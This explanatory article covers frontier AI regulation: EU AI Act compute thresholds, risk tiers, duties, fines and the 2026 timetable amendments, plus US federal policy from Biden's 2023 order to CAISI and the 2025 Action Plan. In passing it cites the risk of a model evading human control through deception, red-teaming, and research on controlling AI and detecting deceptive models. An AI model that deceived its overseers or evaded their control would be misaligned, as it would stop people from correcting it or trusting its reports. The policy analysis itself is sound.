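# Frontier AI regulation in the EU and the US: the AI Act's timetable, the omnibus amendments and US federal policy

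## Frontier AI and how the two systems make law

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy on the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union regulates these models through the AI Act of 2024, a binding statute whose duties take effect in stages. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Its presidents have relied on executive orders and voluntary testing, while several states have passed their own laws, which the federal government has been trying to override since 2025. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, largely to give firms more time to comply, while the US government was moving towards voluntary review of models before release.

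### Which models count

The term "frontier model" has no single agreed definition. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, apply to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). That definition is relative, so a model can be at the frontier one year and far behind it two years later without having changed. In Epoch AI's public database, *Data on AI Models*, frontier models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. This criterion is easier to measure, but its threshold moves just as fast.

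Companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them, so lawmakers have mostly preferred a fixed threshold. They set it in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The higher figure has since appeared in US state laws and in bills. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, then has extra duties.

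The case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) starts from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more damage if it fails, because more people rely on it. Each of these links is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Its advantages are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. Tests for dangerous capabilities track risk better, but they are harder to run and need a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to select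 which models regulators look at, and relying mostly on closer examination to choose safeguards.

The estimate itself is short. For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments) in the training run. The six reflects how training works. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations while the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more while the training program works backwards from the error to find out how to adjust it. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

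6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is well over the EU threshold but only about a third of the American one. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, which here gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25. Anywhere in that range, the model would still be above the EU threshold and below the American one.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. On the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, at 50 per cent of peak speed, the model above would need about 20 million chip-hours, or ten thousand chips running for twelve weeks. The smallest of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, almost 500 times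 less compute than the model above.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The Commission counts fine-tuning after the main run and the generation of private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation). Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent.

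The main weakness of training compute as a proxy is that the capability a given amount of it produces keeps changing. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given level of performance, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats as the most widely discussed threat to rules of this kind. Distillation also lowers it, and the Commission does not count the parent model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. More computation during use can also make up for less training, since a model that drafts many answers, or reasons at length before it replies, can match a larger model that answers in one go. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a single-pass design and perhaps 10^24 in a design that relies on more computation during use. A model like the second one would fall below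 both the European and the American thresholds.

A fixed threshold also captures too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and most of them will be far from the frontier. Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to either handle this larger number of models or raise the threshold. If they raise it, however, more small, efficient models will fall below it. Heim and Koessler concede that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move over time.

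The researcher Sara Hooker has gone further and called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted. Heim and Koessler answer that she misjudges what the thresholds are for. They seem to have the stronger argument on the use of thresholds as a first filter, since measures that track risk more closely, such as risk estimates and capability tests, are much harder to obtain and not available early enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly says that regulators accept imperfect proxies because they are easier to administer and companies can predict the result. The EU also has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

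### How the EU makes rules

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result, and each member state then writes its own law to reach it. *Regulation*, an entry in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, explains that a regulation binds companies and individuals in every member state directly, without national legislation, and that they can rely on it in national courts. The AI Act is a regulation (2024/1689), so a San Francisco developer that offers a model in the EU faces the same text in Lisbon as in Helsinki.

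The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on the text. The Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, and the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records Parliament's position of 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision of 29 June.

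Parliament and Council leave many details for the Commission to fill in later. Through a delegated act, the Commission can supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, the law itself must define the scope and duration of this power, and Parliament and Council can object to a particular act or revoke the power. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. Implementing acts are more limited. The Commission uses them to set uniform rules for carrying out the law, such as the procedure for evaluating a model or imposing a fine.

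Guidelines rank below all of these. The compute formula above comes from guidelines, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on them says that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission says it will still base its enforcement on them, so a provider who ignores them is relying on the Court to disagree with the Commission.

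Much of the practical detail is in harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards turn the AI Act's broad duties into steps an engineer can follow. They are voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, helps a provider demonstrate compliance until standards exist, but it doesn't give that presumption. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" by implementing act. Standards were late for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's fullest product rules because of their use or their role in a product's safety. The opening recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 list this delay among the reasons for amending the Act.

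The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems built for particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office some of those systems as well. This division of supervision departs from the usual pattern in EU law, in which, according to EUR-Lex's summary of implementing acts, member states are primarily responsible for carrying out binding acts.

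### How the United States makes rules

The nearest American equivalent of an EU regulation is a federal statute, which Congress passes and the president signs. It binds firms across the country. Congress has passed no statute that sets general safety duties for frontier models, so federal policy has relied on weaker instruments.

The most visible of them is the executive order, a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. In *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Richards (2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress. Courts test this with Justice Robert Jackson's scheme from the *Youngstown* steel case of 1952. Under it, the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action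 goes against the will of Congress. Orders are also easy to undo. Biden's 2023 order, with its 10^26 threshold, lasted until his successor revoked it in January 2025.

A federal agency can bind private firms by issuing a rule if Congress has given it authority over the subject. The agency normally has to publish a draft and take comments first, and companies can challenge the final rule in court. A policy statement is quicker and lighter because it only announces how the agency interprets existing law. The government also uses voluntary agreements with developers, such as those that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, test their models.

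US states can legislate without federal permission because they hold a general power, called the police power, to protect health, safety and welfare. A state AI law binds the firms it covers unless a higher law overrides it. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause, reproduced in Justia's *Task of the Supreme Court Under the Clause*, gives that higher status to the Constitution itself, federal laws made in pursuance of it, and treaties.

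The courts have developed this clause into the doctrine of preemption, under which federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides the doctrine into express and implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains explicit language overriding state law, and implied when judges infer that effect from the federal law's structure and purpose. Judges may find that federal regulation fills a whole field, as it does in nuclear safety, that a firm cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs Congress's aims. All of these inquiries depend on what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has inconsistently applied a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers.

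Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than federal law, or a floor, which displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force.

An executive order fits badly into this scheme. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), a law firm analysis, concludes that the order has no preemptive force on its own because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorised. Nor can the order preempt state laws on the ground that they obstruct federal law, since there must be a federal law to obstruct, and the order acknowledges that no national AI standard exists yet. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, had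 reached the same view from a leaked draft, and observed that the draft did not purport to preempt anything by itself. A month later, Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found the signed version virtually identical in substance.

The president can direct officials to look for stronger ways to counter state laws. The order tells the Justice Department to sue states, asks agencies to consider rules and policy statements, and threatens to withhold some federal grants. A rule preempts state law only if Congress gave the agency power to regulate the matter, and a policy statement alone generally cannot, though a company may cite one in court. Bullock expected the threat to grants, which does not involve preemption, to influence states most. The Justice Department can also argue that a state law breaches the Constitution directly, for example by discriminating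 against businesses from other states, but it could have argued that without the order.

Even a good preemption argument has no effect until someone raises it in court. A company can raise it as a defence when a state tries to enforce its law, or sue the responsible official beforehand if enforcement is a credible threat. Another state can sue if it can show an injury, and so can the federal government. Ropes & Gray warn that companies must keep obeying the state law until a court strikes it down. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) summed up the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

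### Entry into force and application

An EU regulation enters into force on the day it becomes part of EU law, and its provisions apply from the day people have to follow them. Almost every European date in this subject depends on this distinction, which press reports often blur. Normally the two dates are the same: the date the regulation names or, if it names none, 20 days after publication. For the AI Act, the legislators set separate dates. The Act was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July 2024, according to EUR-Lex, and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but no company had to do anything differently then. The first bans, on eight practices such as social scoring, began to apply in February 2025, and the original timetable ran to August 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual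 abuse material, which the 2026 amendments added and which applies from December 2026.

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Most importantly, the regulation gave companies more time before the duties on high-risk systems apply. Its entry into force could therefore mean that makers of these systems had less to do that summer than they had expected.

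Duties can apply before a regulator has the power to enforce them. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. The Commission insisted in its guidelines that the duties were binding in the meantime, so a provider that launched a new model during that year without the required documentation was breaking the law.

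## The AI Act as adopted in 2024 and its original timetable

The Commission's first full draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The legislators added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and reached a compromise on the whole text in December 2023. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, calls the Act essentially product safety legislation. It treats an AI system much like a toy or a medical device, which the manufacturer has to make safe before selling it, and it imposes stricter duties on riskier systems.

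The Act covers any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, as are systems built solely for scientific research.

### The risk tiers

The European Commission describes four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. General-purpose models are outside this scale and have their own rules in Chapter V, because a model with many uses can't be ranked by any single one.

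Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier. Most of the eight original bans are narrower than their usual labels suggest. The ban on manipulation, for example, covers only techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Social scoring is illegal if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but they may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Other bans cover exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring traits such as race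 or sexual orientation from biometric data.

The eighth ban, on live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, has the most exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list. National law must first permit this, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

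A system can enter the second tier, high risk, in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. *AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a chart by the law firm Goodwin, lists that annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, immigration and the administration of justice. Software that sorts CVs is a standard example from employment.

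The high-risk duties do not apply directly to some Annex I products, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under those sectors' laws.

A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people. A tool that converts CVs to a common format could probably qualify, while one that scores applicants on their likely performance almost certainly could not. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where regulators can find it.

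In practice, the limited-risk category consists of the transparency duties in Article 50. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants may have to meet both sets.

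All other AI systems, such as spam filters, are subject to no new product rules, though their providers can follow a voluntary code of conduct. Article 4 contained the original Act's only duty covering every provider and deployer. It required them to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning enough knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

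### What high-risk providers and deployers must do

Articles 9 to 17 contain most of a provider's duties.

| Duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse; reduce them; test against measures and thresholds set beforehand; repeat throughout the system's life |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; look for harmful biases and correct them |
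| Documentation (Article 11) | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build in automatic records of events, so that others can trace what the system did |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell deployers the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it |
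| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each; protect against attacks such as poisoned training data |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports, and say who is responsible for what |

These requirements depend heavily on the meaning of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit on how often a CV-sorting system may wrongly reject a good candidate, or how much its error rates may differ between men and women. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail.

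Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider does this itself. A provider of biometric systems may do so only if it has applied either harmonised standards in full or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority. Makers of products such as medical devices add the AI requirements to the assessment they already undergo. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and, for most Annex III systems, registers in the EU database. A system that is later substantially modified needs a new assessment.

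Deployers have fewer obligations. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and anyone who uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

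A deployer can become a provider without having built anything. Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may take on all the duties in the table above.

### Fines

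Article 99 sets three maximum fines, each of them a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7 per cent for breaking the bans in Article 5
- €15 million or 3 per cent for breaching the main duties on high-risk systems and the transparency duties
- €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

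A company with a turnover of €2 billion that sells a banned system can therefore be fined up to €140 million, because 7 per cent of its turnover is more than €35 million. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million in the first two tiers and €750 million in the third. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures. National authorities or courts impose these fines. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover under a separate article.

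The literacy duty is not on Article 99's list. Member states could still penalise a breach under their general power to set penalties, but the Act specified no amount for the penalty.

### The original dates

Article 113 set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with some provisions applying earlier and others later. The table draws on Article 113 and the pre-omnibus version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

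| Original date | Provisions | What started |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | None | Entry into force only |
| 2 February 2025 | Chapters I and II | Definitions, the literacy duty and the eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter III Section 4; Chapters V, VII and XII; Article 78 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance, penalties and confidentiality |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, except Article 6(1) | Duties on Annex III systems, transparency duties, fines for providers of general-purpose models, and at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state |
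| 2 August 2027 | Article 6(1) and the duties that follow from it | Duties on AI in Annex I products |

The 2026 amendments changed the start dates of the last two groups of high-risk duties. Those on Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Commission's current timeline puts the last main milestone on 2 August 2028.

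Article 111 dealt with AI that was already on the market. It gave no grace period for banned practices. Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems sold before 2 August 2026 were exempt unless their design changed significantly after that date, so a CV-sorting system launched in July 2026 could have stayed exempt indefinitely if its maker left the design alone. This gave companies a reason to launch early and update as little as possible. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design had not changed. Components of the EU's own large databases, such as the Schengen Information System, had until the end of 2030.

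The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, explain the staggered dates. The bans came first because the legislators considered the risks unacceptable and wanted the bans to affect other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits, even before regulators could enforce them. The rules for general-purpose models came next because the technology was developing quickly. The high-risk duties depended on institutions that did not yet exist, so the rules for setting up those institutions applied a year earlier, from August 2025.

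Each member state first had to name a notifying authority, which approves testing bodies, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale. A testing body could then apply for approval. After the notifying authority told the Commission and the other member states of its choice, they had two weeks to object, or two months if the body had no accreditation certificate. The body could start assessing products only after that period. A government that was late in naming its notifying authority therefore delayed every later step in its country.

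Experts draft each standard, national members comment on it in a public enquiry and normally vote on it, and the Commission then assesses it. Systems that follow a standard are presumed to comply only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Without standards, a maker of CV-sorting software could still assess its own product but would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. If the Commission had not issued common specifications either, a maker of facial recognition software could not assess its own product and would need a notified body, which might not exist yet.

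### February 2025: bans without enforcement

The bans and the literacy duty began to apply on 2 February 2025, with no fines to back them. The penalty rules started six months later, and member states had until then to name their authorities. The Commission published two sets of guidelines to help companies, one on the banned practices and one on what counts as an AI system.

The law firm Simmons & Simmons argues in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that, contrary to many reports, the authorities' investigatory powers did not apply in full even from August 2025. Article 113 supports this reading, because it brought forward the chapter on penalties but left the chapter containing the investigatory powers to apply from the general date of August 2026. The Commission's original timeline also had enforcement starting then. For up to eighteen months after the bans became binding, regulators therefore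 had little means of enforcing them under the Act, and a private lawsuit was probably the more realistic way to invoke them.

The AI literacy duty lasted less than two years in its original form. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but they must still take measures to support it. The recitals of the EU's 2026 amending regulation record complaints that the strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

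### What was late by the end of 2025

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, for AI standards in 2023, with delivery due by August 2025. In April 2025 the two bodies told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. Slides in a 2025 document from the Council of the EU put the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, when the duties they were meant to explain would be about to start or already in force. The slides attribute the delay to the technical difficulty of first-of-their-kind standards, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

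The standards bodies then tried to speed up their work. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards froze new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes further measures the boards adopted in mid-October. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, the boards would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The target was now the fourth quarter of 2026, two to five months after the original start of the Annex III duties. As of 23 October 2025, the public enquiry on the key quality management standard had not begun.

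According to the law firm CMS, several members of the responsible committee objected that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied that every draft would still go to the full working groups and to public enquiry. The objection has some merit, because the standards will largely determine what "acceptable" risk means for people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan, and under the fast track a valid criticism might not be addressed until a second edition. But a slower process would have left companies without standards for even longer.

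The Commission could fall back on writing common specifications itself. In April 2025 its spokesperson told Euronews that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if needed. But the Act allows common specifications only if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable period, and the standards bodies kept promising to deliver within about a year.

National governments were also behind. They were supposed to name their authorities and adopt penalty rules by 2 August 2025, but according to the 2026 amending regulation, governance and conformity assessment were set up late at national level. The regulation states that these delays, together with the missing standards, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

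The parts of the Act that started on time were those that depended least on this groundwork. In late 2025 the European Commission noted that the bans and the duties on general-purpose models already applied, but most provisions, including those on high-risk systems, did not. Its consultations that year had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice, and in November the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support.

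## US federal policy from the 2023 Biden order to the July 2025 Action Plan

The United States imposed a duty on frontier developers before the EU did. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, weeks before EU legislators reached a compromise on the AI Act. Most of the order directed federal agencies to act on subjects from housing discrimination to privacy, but section 4.2 required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models.

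### The reporting duty

The text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied the duty to "dual-use foundation models". Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from exploiting these capabilities.

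Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a specialised biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and, at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

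Developers had to tell the government what training they planned, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They did not need permission to train or release a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, the red-teaming requirement covered only tests that developers had already run.

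Biden based the duty to report safety tests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets Commerce collect information from industry. The order therefore describes its purpose as ensuring that safe and reliable AI remains available, including for national defence. This is an indirect justification for asking a software company about its safety tests, but it gave the duty a statutory basis that most of the order lacked. Biden used emergency economic powers for a related measure, telling Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

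By January 2024 Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, according to a White House fact sheet in the archive of the American Presidency Project. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) infers that Commerce did this through a mandatory survey. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting requirement. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months, would have to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. Failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The bureau expected the thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use were below 10^26 operations.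 Public comments were due by 11 October 2024, just over three months before the order behind the proposal was revoked.

The voluntary side of Biden's policy lasted longer. His administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the NBC News report *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The institute was part of NIST, which the order had directed to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. It could not require anyone to hand over a model and worked through agreements instead. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

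### The reversal of January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, Counsel Stack's copy of part of the federal code.

Revoking the Biden order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, therefore directed three White House advisers to review all those actions and identify any that might obstruct the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, and to grant every available exemption while they did so. The order also gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its instructions on federal agencies' own AI.

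The new policy was to maintain and extend American "dominance" in AI, which Trump justified in the order as good for people's wellbeing, the economy and the country's security. The order also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It imposed no duties on companies. Its main product was to be an action plan, due within 180 days.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden Commerce Department issued on 15 January 2025, would have bound firms more tightly than the reporting duty did. It capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world and restricted exports of model weights above a compute threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restrictions on weights the first of their kind. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's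 *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation.

Commerce did this by press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office on whether the Congressional Review Act covered the announcement, describes it as a statement that Commerce would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Until a formal rescission, exporters could rely only on that statement. The administration also had difficulty replacing the rule. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

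### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

CAISI's mission changed less than this language suggests. CAISI stayed inside NIST and would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for capabilities that threaten national security, and help write voluntary standards. The statement also made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It would compare American and foreign systems and look for backdoors in those of adversaries. Biden's government had created the body to study the risks of AI, but it would now also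 represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the move as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) interpreted it as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The list of risks partly supports both views. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, all of which the 2023 order had covered. But the statement does not list the order's third example, a model that evades human control by deception, as a risk of American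 models. The nearest equivalent is the search for covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems.

The testing agreements were the most durable part of Biden's frontier policy, and CAISI signed more of them in 2026. They probably survived because they required nothing the new administration objected to. Developers took part voluntarily, and the government learned early what their models could do.

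### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, as the 180 days ran out. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It makes recommendations to federal agencies but introduces no new laws or regulatory mandates, as the law firm blog Workplace Privacy Report notes in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It therefore imposes no obligations on developers. Its influence on firms and states would have to come through agencies' later decisions, especially those about federal funding.

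The plan discusses frontier models mainly in its third pillar. It says the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of these risks in partnership with developers, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date. The plan justifies testing American models partly on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so adversaries will soon have models with the same dangerous capabilities.

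The plan also proposes guidelines for agencies' own evaluations, secure testbeds for testing new systems, and meetings between agencies and researchers at least twice a year. It suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That would give test results some influence on regulation without a new statute, though the plan leaves this to each regulator.

The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, was to lead a programme on interpretability (the study of how a model produces its outputs), ways of controlling AI systems, and their resistance to attack. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, connects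 this programme to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work. The research is no less useful for safety because of its military motive, since finding out whether a model is deceiving its users takes much the same tools as finding out whether it will work in combat.

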